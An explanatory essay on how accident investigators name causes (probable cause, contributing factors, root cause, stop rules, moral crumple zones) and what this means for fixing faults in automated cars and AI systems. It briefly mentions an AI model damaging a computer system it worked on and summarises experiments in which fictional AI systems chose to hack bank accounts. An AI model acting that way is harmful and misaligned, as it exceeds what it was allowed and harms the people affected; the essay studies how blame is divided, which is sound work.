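# How conventions for naming causes affect which AI failures get fixed

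## What do investigators mean by probable cause, contributing factor and root cause?

Accident investigators try to establish what happened in a crash, an explosion or some other harmful event, and why, usually to prevent it from happening again. They tend to finish with a short statement of cause that uses set terms. "Probable cause", "contributing factor" and "root cause" are among the most common in English. These terms developed in transport law, international aviation and factory management. People now also use them for failures of artificial intelligence, such as a car that steered itself into an obstacle or an AI model that damaged the computer system it was working on. Regulators and manufacturers may use a statement of cause to decide what needs repair, so the choice of term could affect which faults in an AI system get fixed. People disagree about how large this effect is, and judging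 it requires first knowing what the terms mean.

### One crash, five conditions

Suppose a woman is driving on a motorway at night, at 70 miles per hour, with her car's partial driving automation switched on. The system steers and controls speed while she watches the road and stands ready to take over. Engineers also call this Level 2 automation, after a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used SAE's definition in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two deadly collisions in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Under that definition, the driver is responsible for monitoring the surroundings, which includes spotting hazards and noticing when the automation has failed. Some Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let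 drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, but the drivers must still supervise.

The woman is entering an address on the centre screen. She looks down for four seconds, up for half a second, then down for another four, and her car travels about 125 metres during each long look. A car has broken down in the lane ahead. Her car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it detects an imminent collision, but it does not recognise the stopped car and never brakes. A camera tracks her gaze and triggers an alert after five unbroken seconds of looking away. Each glance at the road restarts the count, so no alert sounds. (The Fords in the NTSB's two investigations had a timer that worked this way.) Federal regulators have set no binding standard for driver monitoring that would have ruled out such a timer. The woman's car hits the stopped one and kills its driver.

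At least five conditions lie behind the death:

1. The driver was looking at the screen.
2. The AEB did not brake.
3. The driver monitoring was too weak to interrupt her.
4. A car was standing in the lane.
5. No binding standard required better monitoring.

Each of them passes the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. An investigator applies the test by changing one condition, leaving the others alone, and working out whether the crash still happens. If the driver had been watching the road, she would have braked or changed lanes. If the AEB had recognised the obstacle, the car would have stopped before hitting it. If the monitor had had a timer that added up short glances, an alert would have brought her eyes back to the road while there was still room to brake. Without the broken-down car, there would have been nothing to hit.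 The argument for the missing standard has more steps. If regulators had written one, the manufacturer would have built a stricter monitor, the monitor would have alerted the driver in time, and she would have reacted.

Investigators of real crashes have to estimate all of those links, which an invented example can simply stipulate, and their estimates are often imprecise. The NTSB could not establish why the other car in San Antonio had stopped in its lane. In Philadelphia, the Ford was traveling at 72 miles per hour where the limit was 45. The NTSB concluded only that at the posted limit the car's warning and braking systems "would have been more likely" to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

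The result of the but-for test can also depend on a detail unrelated to the machine. Suppose the woman had fainted instead of looking at the screen. No alert could have roused her, so the weak monitor would no longer pass the test, even though every car of that model would still have the same monitor. In both cases the monitor is a design gap, meaning a missing or inadequate feature, limit or safeguard, whether or not it affected a given accident. It poses the same danger to everyone else who drives that model, whichever way the accident happened.

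The test also doesn't rank the conditions. Five pass it here, and so would the building of the road and the driver's decision to go out that evening. Nobody wants all of these in a report. Causal selection means picking one or a few of the conditions that pass and calling them "the cause". People do it constantly. After a house fire, for example, they name the faulty wire and leave out the oxygen. They tend to pick conditions that were unusual, that broke a rule, or that they can change themselves. A traffic officer looking at the invented crash would probably name the driver, a brake engineer the AEB, and a highway authority the obstruction that nobody had cleared. They could agree on every fact and still name different causes. The formal labels are largely conventions for making this selection.

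### Probable cause

American transport investigators name a cause because Congress requires it. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1131, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must "establish the facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause of" accidents in several kinds of transport, including any highway accident it selects. The phrase "probable cause" is at least as old as the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, in which Congress required a report on the circumstances of each aircraft accident "and the probable cause thereof". It is unrelated to the probable cause that American police need for an arrest.

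Section 1131 does not define "probable cause". It gives no rule for choosing among the conditions behind an accident and does not mention contributing factors. The Board's procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 831* (2021), provide for "one or more probable causes". Congress lets other federal agencies take part in an investigation but not in the decision about probable cause, and the Board's rules exclude state and local agencies from that decision too. This exclusion is useful when one of the conditions under study is a regulator's own inaction, such as the missing standard here.

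According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 60 in rail, highway, marine and pipeline transport together. It tries to finish each investigation within 12 to 24 months. Staff gather facts, work out the sequence of events and draft a report that includes a probable cause. The cause becomes official only when the director of the office concerned approves the draft or the Board's members adopt it at a public meeting. A preliminary report comes out after about a month, but it contains only facts from the scene, and in its *Media Resources* the NTSB asks journalists not to use them to speculate about probable cause.

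The statement is brief, and for the San Antonio crash it was three sentences long. In the first, the NTSB named the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicle because of distraction, stemming from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. The other two began "Contributing to the crash" and "Also contributing". Factors listed after those words rank below the probable cause, though the NTSB does not specify how far below.

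### Contributing factor

The definition of "contributing factor" has to come from aviation. *Annex 13* (2024) to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets out how member states should investigate aircraft accidents. It defines causes as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof" that led to the accident. Contributing factors come from the same list, but their link to the accident is looser. They are things that, "if eliminated, avoided or absent, would have reduced the probability" of an accident or made its consequences less severe.

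Under ICAO's definition of a contributing factor, an investigator has to show only that the crash would otherwise have been less likely or less harmful. Suppose that a better AEB system would have slowed the woman's car from 70 to 40 miles per hour before the impact. The collision would still have happened, so the AEB fails the but-for test for the collision. It still meets ICAO's definition, because the other driver would have had a better chance of surviving. Unlike the NTSB's practice, ICAO's wording does not rank contributing factors below causes. It also explicitly includes omissions, although whether something that did not happen can be a cause is disputed.

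ICAO defined contributing factors only in 2013, after a debate over whether investigators should keep using the word "causes". Delegates discussed the question in Montréal in October 2008, and ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* (2008) records both sides. Courts use the word "cause" when they attribute blame and award compensation, so using it in a safety report can lead to confusion, and some states were treating accidents as crimes. The aerospace manufacturers' international council, ICCAIA (2008), told the meeting that accidents often result from a string of events, and that "cause" may imply that there are "culprits".

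The argument for keeping the word "causes" was that legislators, regulators, journalists and the industry all benefit from a clear official explanation of why an accident happened. One view at the meeting was that an authority that failed to give one could lose its influence on safety, and that organisations with less expertise or impartiality might step in. The delegates agreed on a compromise: States may write "causes", "contributing factors" or both, but whichever they choose, the list should include "both the immediate and the deeper systemic" ones.

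Pilots still object to the word "causes" in final reports. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), their international federation, IFALPA, asks ICAO to drop it altogether. The federation argues that although final reports can run to hundreds of pages, the media often read only the paragraph headed "causes", which gives the public the false impression that a few easily avoided errors explain everything. It offers no figures for this, and it represents people whom investigators often name in such paragraphs. But it can point to authorities in Argentina, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay that have either never used the word or stopped using it. Australia has also stopped, and sorts its conclusions into its own categories. These countries still explain accidents, so the fear in 2008 that dropping the word would leave them unexplained looks overdone.

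### Root cause

Root cause analysis comes from industry. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, ran a machine shop where breakdowns kept coming back because his staff patched the first problem they found. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which teaches Toyota's methods, dates his best-known example to the 1950s. In the version in its *5 Whys*, a machine stops because an overload has blown a fuse. The overload came from a bearing without enough lubrication. The lubrication pump was not pumping enough because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scraps.

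A manager who asked "why" once would replace the fuse, and one who asked a few more times would replace the pump, but in either case the machine would stop again. Fitting a strainer keeps the problem from recurring. Ohno's staff sometimes asked "why" three times and sometimes eight, so the number five is not a rule. The method is also used outside factories. *5 Whys*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), is a template for people who run hospitals and clinics.

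A root cause is the underlying condition at which an analyst stops, believing that correcting it would prevent a recurrence. The decision to stop follows some stop rule, even if the analyst hasn't written one down. Ohno could have gone on to ask why the pump's designers had left out the strainer, but he didn't need to, because he could fit one himself.

His machine had a single chain of causes, at least as he told the story. The invented crash has several, and the analyst's first answer determines which one the analysis follows. One answer is that the driver did not brake. She was looking at the screen, and nothing alerted her because each glance at the road restarted the timer. The manufacturer's engineers had counted only unbroken looks away, and no standard required them to do otherwise. Another answer is that the AEB did not brake, and that chain never reaches the driver. The AEB did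 not brake because its software was not confident that the object ahead was a car. Engineers had set the confidence threshold high so that cars would not brake suddenly for signs and bridges, which the sensors could not tell apart from cars at that speed. Each chain ends in a plausible root cause, but causal selection has already taken place at the first "why", where it is easy to miss.

### The same crash under each label

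| Label | How an investigator might write up the invented crash | The fix a reader would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause alone | The driver failed to respond to the stopped car because she was distracted. | Driver education, policing, sterner warnings in the manual |
| Probable cause with contributing factors, as the NTSB ranks them | The same sentence, then the AEB's failure to detect the car and the weak driver monitoring. | A change in drivers first, then better braking and monitoring |
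| Contributing factors in ICAO's sense | All five conditions in one list, unranked. | Several changes, in no order of priority |
| Root cause, starting from the driver | The monitor's timer restarted at every glance, and no standard forbade it. | A new timer, or a binding standard |
| Root cause, starting from the AEB | The sensors could not tell a stopped car from a sign or a bridge at 70 miles per hour. | Better sensors, or a lower maximum speed for the automation |

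All five write-ups are true, and an investigator could defend any of them, but they differ in what a hurried reader would miss. Someone who read only the probable cause would not learn that the car had a driver monitor, or that the monitor's timer was faulty. ICAO's list leaves nothing out, but it would not help a manufacturer that could afford only one change decide which to make. The root causes are the most useful to an engineer because each identifies a specific task, but each omits the other causal chain entirely.

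A narrow statement of cause does more harm if people use it to decide what to fix. An organisation that has the whole report can also look for problems to fix in the rest of it.

### Explaining, preventing, blaming and paying

People disagree about the word "cause" partly because they want to use one statement to explain an accident, prevent the next one, assign blame and decide liability.

Explaining the invented crash requires all five conditions and the links between them. Someone trying to prevent similar crashes has more choice about which condition to focus on, because the most useful one to change may have played only a small part that night. A new timer would affect every car of that model, while a fine for the woman would affect only her and perhaps a few people who heard about it. Blame requires a person or organisation that did wrong and could have done otherwise. The driver meets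 that test, and an engineer who knew about the timer might, but the owner of a car that broke down without warning does not.

Liability is the question of who must pay or answer in law, and courts decide it by their own rules about duty, proof and damages. A cause can therefore matter much more for prevention than for liability. Of the causes listed, the missing standard may be the most important to fix to prevent further deaths, but courts seldom award damages for a regulator's failure to write a rule.

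On paper, the rules for safety investigations separate prevention from blame and liability. Under ICAO's Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The definitions of causes, contributing factors and safety recommendations carry similar disclaimers. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties and are "not conducted for the purpose of determining the rights, liabilities, or blame" of anyone. If the Attorney General, in consultation with the Board's chair, concludes that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the Board must give the FBI priority but may continue its own work.

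Congress backed the separation with a rule of evidence. Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, neither side in a lawsuit for damages over an accident can use any part of the Board's report about it, as evidence or in any other way. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The opposing side had argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible. The Board's regulations make a similar distinction. The definitions in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* place the probable cause in the "Board accident report", which the ban covers, and treat the investigators' factual report separately.

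Section 1154(b) covers only lawsuits for damages, so a newspaper, an employer or a neighbour can still read "the driver's failure to respond" as a verdict. The pilots' federation makes this complaint, saying that calling an error a cause "always implies blame". ICAO's drafters warned that safety could suffer too, because people may become reluctant to cooperate with later investigations if investigators' records appear in criminal or disciplinary proceedings.

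### From findings to recommendations

An NTSB highway report has four main parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and recommendations. ICAO recommends the same order for aircraft accident reports. The conclusions begin with the findings, a numbered and sometimes long list of conclusions from the analysis, followed by a one-paragraph statement of probable cause. In a safety recommendation, the NTSB asks a named organisation to make a change.

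In its 2026 report on the two Ford crashes, the NTSB made 20 findings, wrote one statement of probable cause for each crash and issued six new recommendations. In some findings, the Board only ruled out possible factors. Neither the weather nor the mechanical condition of the Fords contributed to either crash, and the emergency services responded in good time. Other findings concern the drivers. Finding 15 concerns a gap in the system's design. A brief glance at the road could reset the alert timer, which in the Board's view left the system unable to deal effectively with distraction.

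The timer appears in neither statement of probable cause. The Board still recommended that Ford revise the driver monitoring in its new vehicles to detect short distractions that add up over time. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, to require monitoring that meets that standard in all new Level 2 cars. An investigator could treat the invented crash the same way, naming the driver in the statement of cause and raising the timer in a letter to the manufacturer.

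Recommendations can do this because they rest on the analysis. Investigators typically lay out the evidence, state a conclusion in a sentence that begins "the NTSB concludes", and immediately give the Board's resulting recommendation. The same conclusion then appears among the findings. Congress also requires a summary of the information behind each recommendation, and in the Ford report all six summaries cite pages of the analysis and none cites the probable cause.

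Two of the six recommendations address gaps in crash reporting and data recording, which could not have caused either crash. The investigators found that Ford's data links did not transmit direct signs of a collision, such as the firing of an airbag, and that without federal requirements, records of what the automation was doing beforehand were inconsistent and hard to obtain. The Board asked NHTSA to make manufacturers fit new Level 2 cars with equipment that notifies the manufacturer of reportable crashes, and to require that the cars record driver alerts, system faults and whether the automation was available or engaged.

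The Board even acted on a problem that it had expressly ruled out as a factor in either crash. When drivers used BlueCruise with their hands on the wheel, the system allowed cruising speeds of up to 113 miles per hour. The investigators called this "clearly excessive" and argued that any guidelines for Level 2 systems should address maximum speeds. The Board then included maximum speeds in its request that the US Department of Transportation write such guidelines.

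Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation are free to refuse these requests, though Board staff stay in contact with them, track what they do and press them to adopt the changes.

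## Why do investigations so often stop at a human error?

An investigator who works backwards from the invented crash soon reaches the driver looking at her screen. Further back are the timer that restarted at every glance and the regulators who had set no standard for it. But every answer to "why" raises another "why", so the investigator has to stop somewhere. In *The concept of human error*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators typically trace the "root cause" to an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. Organisations then put great effort into training schemes, safety campaigns and work systems meant to prevent such errors.

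### Where the search ends

In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen argued that the causes an investigator identifies depend on a pragmatic stop rule. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) lists three such rules from his work. Investigators may stop when missing information prevents them from following the causal path further, when they reach a familiar, abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something with a known cure.

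The driver's glance at the screen satisfies all three. A police officer can establish that she was typing in an address, but he would need the manufacturer's software and design records to find out why the timer restarted, and he probably can't get them. Distraction is familiar to anyone who has investigated a few crashes, and it counts as abnormal because she was supposed to be watching the road. Cures are also available, though weak ones, such as a fine or a sterner warning in the manual.

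These rules don't refer to people, though. A cracked rail or a bald tyre is just as familiar as a distracted driver and easier to replace. On Rasmussen's account, investigators will stop at whatever cause they know well and can act on, so how often they stop at a person depends on who is investigating. An engineer who had seen a hundred AEB systems miss a stopped car might stop at the AEB and never ask about the driver.

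A good investigation can also have a stop rule. Ohno's missing strainer was a good place to stop. A stop rule fails when it ends the investigation at a cause whose available fix does little. Cedergren and Petersen give the example of a train driver who "did not pay sufficient attention". Investigators who stop there learn very little about making the railway safer. They would learn more by asking how much time the driver had, how the company had trained him, whether its rules matched the work he actually did, and how managers scheduled his hours.

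### What investigators look for

Investigators may stop early partly because of the instructions they follow. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a 2009 study by Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel, examined eight accident investigation manuals. It looked at their assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factor they tell investigators to consider, and how they organise the work. Its main conclusion was that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions they started with.

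An investigator who followed one of the manuals to the end would not stop at the driver's error. *Olycksutredning och sedan* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), a later report in Swedish on the same research, describes the manuals' approach as modern. Investigators start from what people had a chance to do right in the situation. They consider people, technology, organisation and information, then ask how the problems arose, for instance through decisions higher up in the organisation.

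All eight manuals relied on what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several strands of events and conditions lead step by step to the harm. An investigator using such a model tends to look for what went wrong in each strand. Cedergren and Petersen point out that a search for deviations and deficiencies excludes accidents in which parts of a system interacted badly although none had failed or was missing. Hollnagel and a co-author made a similar complaint in a piece for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, arguing that linear models are no longer adequate for modern process plants.

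This matters for automated systems because software often does exactly what its engineers specified. In the invented crash, the timer worked as designed, but the driver departed from her instructions. An investigator looking for deviations would find hers and pass over the timer, even with no prejudice against drivers. Investigation methods may also lag behind social and technological change. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008) put the typical lag at 20 years or more.

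Lundberg and Rollenhagen's group also interviewed investigators, mostly in 2007, about what they did in practice. The 25 interviewees worked in road, rail and sea transport, air traffic control, nuclear power, healthcare and workplace safety. They chose remedies based only partly on which causes their analysis had shown to be most important. Their choice also depended on how easily they could think of a concrete remedy, which is close to Rasmussen's rule about available cures. They also met resistance from the organisations that had to pay for changes, and Lundberg and colleagues warn that a balanced investigation can become lopsided if some kinds of remedy are never adopted. These findings rest on the investigators' own accounts, from one country, but the investigators had little reason to invent this weakness.

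Cedergren and Petersen measured which kinds of causes investigators focus on, using 35 railway accident reports that the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009. They picked out every sentence in the analysis sections that described something as contributing to the accident, 1,576 in all, and sorted them into three levels: staff and equipment, company and management, and regulators and government.

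| Level | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and equipment | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

These figures show how rarely investigators traced causes as far as the regulator. They do not show that about 70% of the causes were human errors, because the bottom level covers broken wheels as well as careless drivers. The proportions hardly differ between the two boards that used formal investigation methods and the third, which used none in particular, so better methods might not change much. Cedergren and Petersen think the investigators' backgrounds matter more. Most had been train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic controllers, and they tended to look hardest at the things they knew. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews with two people from each board and includes no investigators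 from other backgrounds for comparison, so it cannot settle the question.

*The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 108 Swedish investigators and found that they differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents.

### The 94% statistic

The best-known claim about human error on the roads is that drivers cause 94% of crashes in the United States. It comes from a survey by the car safety regulator NHTSA, carried out between July 2005 and December 2007. Researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

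For each crash, investigators recorded how the vehicle was moving beforehand, the "critical pre-crash event" that led to the first impact (such as a car drifting out of its lane), the "critical reason" for that event, and associated factors that probably made the crash more likely. The 94% comes from the critical reason alone. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), the fact sheet that made the number famous, defines the critical reason as the immediate cause of the critical event. In many cases, that cause was the last thing to go wrong before the crash.

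This definition is a strict stop rule. The last thing to go wrong before a collision is very often something a driver did or failed to do, because drivers did the steering and braking in the cars of 2005. Researchers also normally assigned only one critical reason per crash. They assigned it to drivers in 94% of crashes, vehicles in 2% and the environment in 2%, and it was unknown in the other 2%. If a distracted driver with worn brakes slid on a wet road, the totals would normally include only one of those three conditions.

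An older American study avoided this problem by allowing an accident to have several causes. Treat and colleagues reported in 1979 that driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents, environmental causes to about a third, and vehicle faults to about an eighth. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, identifies the 92.6% figure as the other likely origin of such claims. The study suggests that drivers play a part in nearly every crash, but it doesn't support the idea that other causes are rare.

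The 2% for vehicles is the least reliable number in the NHTSA survey. Researchers mostly looked at the vehicles from the outside, so they picked up bad tyres and brakes but would have missed most internal faults. NHTSA acknowledged that the vehicle figures might therefore be unrepresentative. If the invented crash had been in the sample, a researcher at the roadside could not have seen the timer and would probably have put the crash down to a "recognition error", the category for inattention and distraction, which made up 41% of the reasons assigned to drivers.

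NHTSA also warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as assigning fault to the driver, the vehicle or the environment. It repeated versions of this warning for each category. According to Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020), the US Secretary of Transportation and various organisations were still citing human error as the cause of crashes five years later. One man in Maine attached the fact sheet, warning included, to testimony in the state legislature. He wrote that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and argued that there was therefore no evidence for vehicle safety inspections. But the researchers behind the 2% figure had not carried out any detailed inspections.

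The number also appealed to advocates of automated driving, because it seems to imply that removing the driver would remove 94% of crashes. The US Department of Transportation used it to make the case for automation in its 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The inference fails even if one accepts the figure, because a machine that replaces the driver also has to recognise hazards and make decisions. Another third of the driver-related reasons were decision errors, such as going too fast for the conditions or misjudging what others would do. Automation may well prevent a large share of these crashes, but how large depends on how well the machine drives, which nobody can work out from a survey of human drivers.

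In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, publicly urged the department to stop using the 94% statistic, arguing that it relieved everyone but drivers, including the department, of responsibility for road safety. The department published a road safety strategy the same month. It assumed that people will make mistakes, which is compatible with driver error in 94% of crashes or even all of them, and called for the designers of roads and vehicles to keep those mistakes from being fatal.

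### The moral crumple zone

Stop rules and coding conventions can push blame onto a person without anyone intending it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a related problem in which someone else benefits. She studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage, and argued that responsibility may fall on a human who had only limited control over the system.

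The term "moral crumple zone" comes from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, the human may bear the brunt of moral and legal responsibility when the overall system malfunctions. This protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. It can happen by accident or by intention, though companies have an obvious interest in phrases such as "user error", which Amazon has used.

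Elish argues that when something goes wrong, people look for one person to hold responsible because social and legal ideas of responsibility still assume that one person is in charge. Designers and managers keep a "human in the loop", which reassures everyone that human judgment can always overrule the machine. But automation spreads control across several people and devices, which changes what that human can do. In the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, she contrasts the rhetoric of fluid cooperation between humans and robots with the more complicated way they share control in practice.

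*Moral crumple zones*, a Memex column by the journalist John Naughton, lists among her cases the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, and a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its cooling water. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic at night. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. In both cases, the people at the controls made serious errors after a machine had given them poor information or handed over control at a bad moment.

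Elish chose accidents that had attracted a lot of attention, so these cases can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Newspapers and official investigators may also treat the same accident differently. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island faulted the operators' actions but also criticised their training, the control room and the regulator. The concept also applies only if the person had limited control, which someone has to establish case by case. The woman in the invented crash had a poor monitor and an AEB that failed, but she chose to type in an address at 70 miles per hour, so she may have deserved some of the blame even if she got too much.

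### How people divide blame between humans and machines

If Elish is right, people told about an accident should tend to blame the human more than the machine. Psychologists have tested this with invented stories, and the results only partly support her.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The main driver steered and a second could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, such as overriding a safe course and hitting the pedestrian, that driver got more of the blame, whether human or machine. In other stories both made mistakes, because the main driver stayed on a course towards the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. If one was a human and the other a machine, participants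 then blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might therefore underreact to faults in automated cars, and that courts relying on juries might fail to regulate them properly.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested similar judgments outside driving. They ran five online studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read about a human and an AI system whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each had caused the losses, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each contribution, which is a version of the but-for test.

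The researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself, and then swapped the roles. These are the average causal ratings:

| What happened in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out | 82 | 62 |
| The human asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI ordered the hacking and the human carried it out | 84 | 56 |
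| The AI asked for money and the human chose to hack | 93 | 27 |

In the first three rows, blame shifted toward the AI once it chose the method. The average blame rating was 87 for the human and 47 for the AI when the human had ordered the hacking, but 50 for the human and 74 for the AI when the AI had chosen to hack. Letting the AI choose the goal too made no significant further difference. The gaps in causal ratings were moderate, with Cohen's d values of 0.52, 0.69 and 0.58 in the first three rows, and the largest blame gap had a d of 0.96. Cohen's d here is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between participants.

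When the roles were swapped, participants also rated a human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing. A human who chose to hack accounts received a causal rating of 93, compared with 80 for an AI. The gap was wider when the hacker was following orders, with ratings of 84 for a human and 62 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as more autonomous and so more able to refuse.

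In the story where the human ordered the hacking, participants judged the losses about equally unlikely without the human and without the AI, so both passed the but-for test to about the same degree. Participants still rated the human 20 points more causal, which is an example of causal selection. Their ratings reflected more than whether the outcome depended on each one, and intention and autonomy seem to explain the difference.

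In the fourth study the researchers added the company that developed the AI. Its staff had either found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors, or skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer a causal rating of about 80 in both versions, so they treated skipping the tests much like ignoring their results. Adding the developer also lowered the human user's ratings, significantly when the AI had chosen to hack, but barely changed the AI's. In the last study the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was described as a single system.

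That last result appeared even though nobody had told participants that the ratings had to add up to 100, and the user had done nothing different. So someone reading a report that mentions only "the driver" and "the car" may judge the driver more harshly than someone who also learns about the camera, the timer and the braking software.

In experiments by Awad's group and by Carro and Lagnado, a party that alone did wrong received more of the blame, even if it was a machine. When both parties were at fault, the human received more than the machine. The findings differ on when machines receive less blame. Awad's group found the reduction when the human and the machine had both made mistakes, while Carro and Lagnado found lower ratings for the AI than for a human in the same role even when only one of them had chosen to hack. Carro and Lagnado's participants also readily held the developer responsible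 once they knew what it had done, which is some reason to doubt that the public will ignore faulty AI. Other findings are mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed humans less than the systems, and a healthcare study that found little difference.

These participants all read short fictional stories in which the facts were certain. Hacking a bank is also a deliberate crime, whereas most of the driver errors in NHTSA's survey were lapses and misjudgments. The experiments are better evidence of how a juror or a newspaper reader might react than of how professional investigators would, because investigators have months to gather evidence and rules to follow. Awad's stories about a failure to intervene are the closest match for Level 2 cars, and they also give Elish the strongest support.

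### When the human is the right target

Some investigators stop at a human error because it is the best place to stop. A driver who drinks and then drives at twice the speed limit has made choices that most people in the same car on the same road would not make. Laws against drink-driving target the driver, and they save lives. Cedergren and Petersen want investigators to look above the level of staff and equipment, but they accept that lessons at that level are valuable and note that much of the improvement in aviation safety came from small technical changes.

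Going further back also has a drawback, because the causal links get weaker with distance, as they did with the missing standard in the invented crash. Blaming "safety culture" or "inadequate regulation" on the basis of weak links can be as uninformative as blaming carelessness. An engineer who decided that a half-second glance should restart the timer made a human error too, so the disagreement is often about whose error to examine.

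One way to decide is to ask what other competent people would have done in the same position. If the manufacturer's records showed that thousands of drivers looked down repeatedly without triggering an alert, replacing this driver with another would change little, and the timer would be the better target. If almost nobody else did this, the case for concentrating on her would be stronger. To make that comparison, investigators need data on uneventful journeys, which a file on a single crash does not contain.

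Investigators can also name the driver as the cause and still recommend fixing the machine. The NTSB did this when it left Ford's alert timer out of its statements of probable cause but asked for a better one. This works only if investigators have examined the machine, since one who looks only at the driver won't learn about the timer. Cedergren and Petersen similarly doubt that recommendations aimed at managers or regulators will achieve much when investigators haven't examined the conditions those people work in.

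## Can a system's failure to act be a cause?

In the invented crash, neither the driver nor the AEB braked. Both failures are omissions, but people may treat them very differently. Almost everyone would readily call the driver's failure to brake a cause of the death. But the manufacturer might argue that the AEB's failure to brake caused nothing, because nobody designed it to recognise a stopped car at 70 miles per hour. Philosophers have long argued about whether omissions can be causes, usually with the example of a plant that dies because nobody watered it.

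### The gardener and everyone else

Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* starts with a gardener who fails to water your plant, which then dies. Intuitively, his failure caused the death, and it passes the but-for test. But the plant would also have lived if the postman or a stranger in Brazil had watered it. If passing the test is enough, their omissions caused the death too. The causes of the crash would likewise include every earlier motorist's failure to tow the broken-down car away. The alternative is to hold that omissions never cause anything, in which case a gardener who lets a whole bed of flowers die has caused none of the deaths.

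Helen Beebee argues in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004) that failures to act are not causes. She takes causation to be a relation between events, such as a spark and a fire. A failure to water a plant is the absence of an event, so it cannot be a cause. In her main example, Flora waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour until one day she stops, and they die. Common sense counts Flora's omission as a cause but not the other neighbours', although they all pass the but-for test, since the orchids would have lived if any of them had watered them. Beebee finds that only habits, duties and expectations distinguish Flora from the others, and she does not think these can settle what caused what. She concludes that anyone who believes in causation by omission must count every neighbour's omission as a cause, which departs from common sense as much as her own view does.

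Beebee's view changes less in practice than it might seem. She still thinks it true that the orchids died *because* Flora failed to water them. That sentence explains the death because we learn from it that the orchids were not watered and would have lived if they had been. An investigator who agreed with her could write that the car hit the obstacle because the AEB did not brake. He would have to avoid the word "caused" for both the AEB's omission and the driver's.

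Dowe takes a similar view in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*. He asks whether he caused the window across the road not to break one morning by not throwing a rock through it. He calls such cases "quasi-causation" and distinguishes them from genuine causation.

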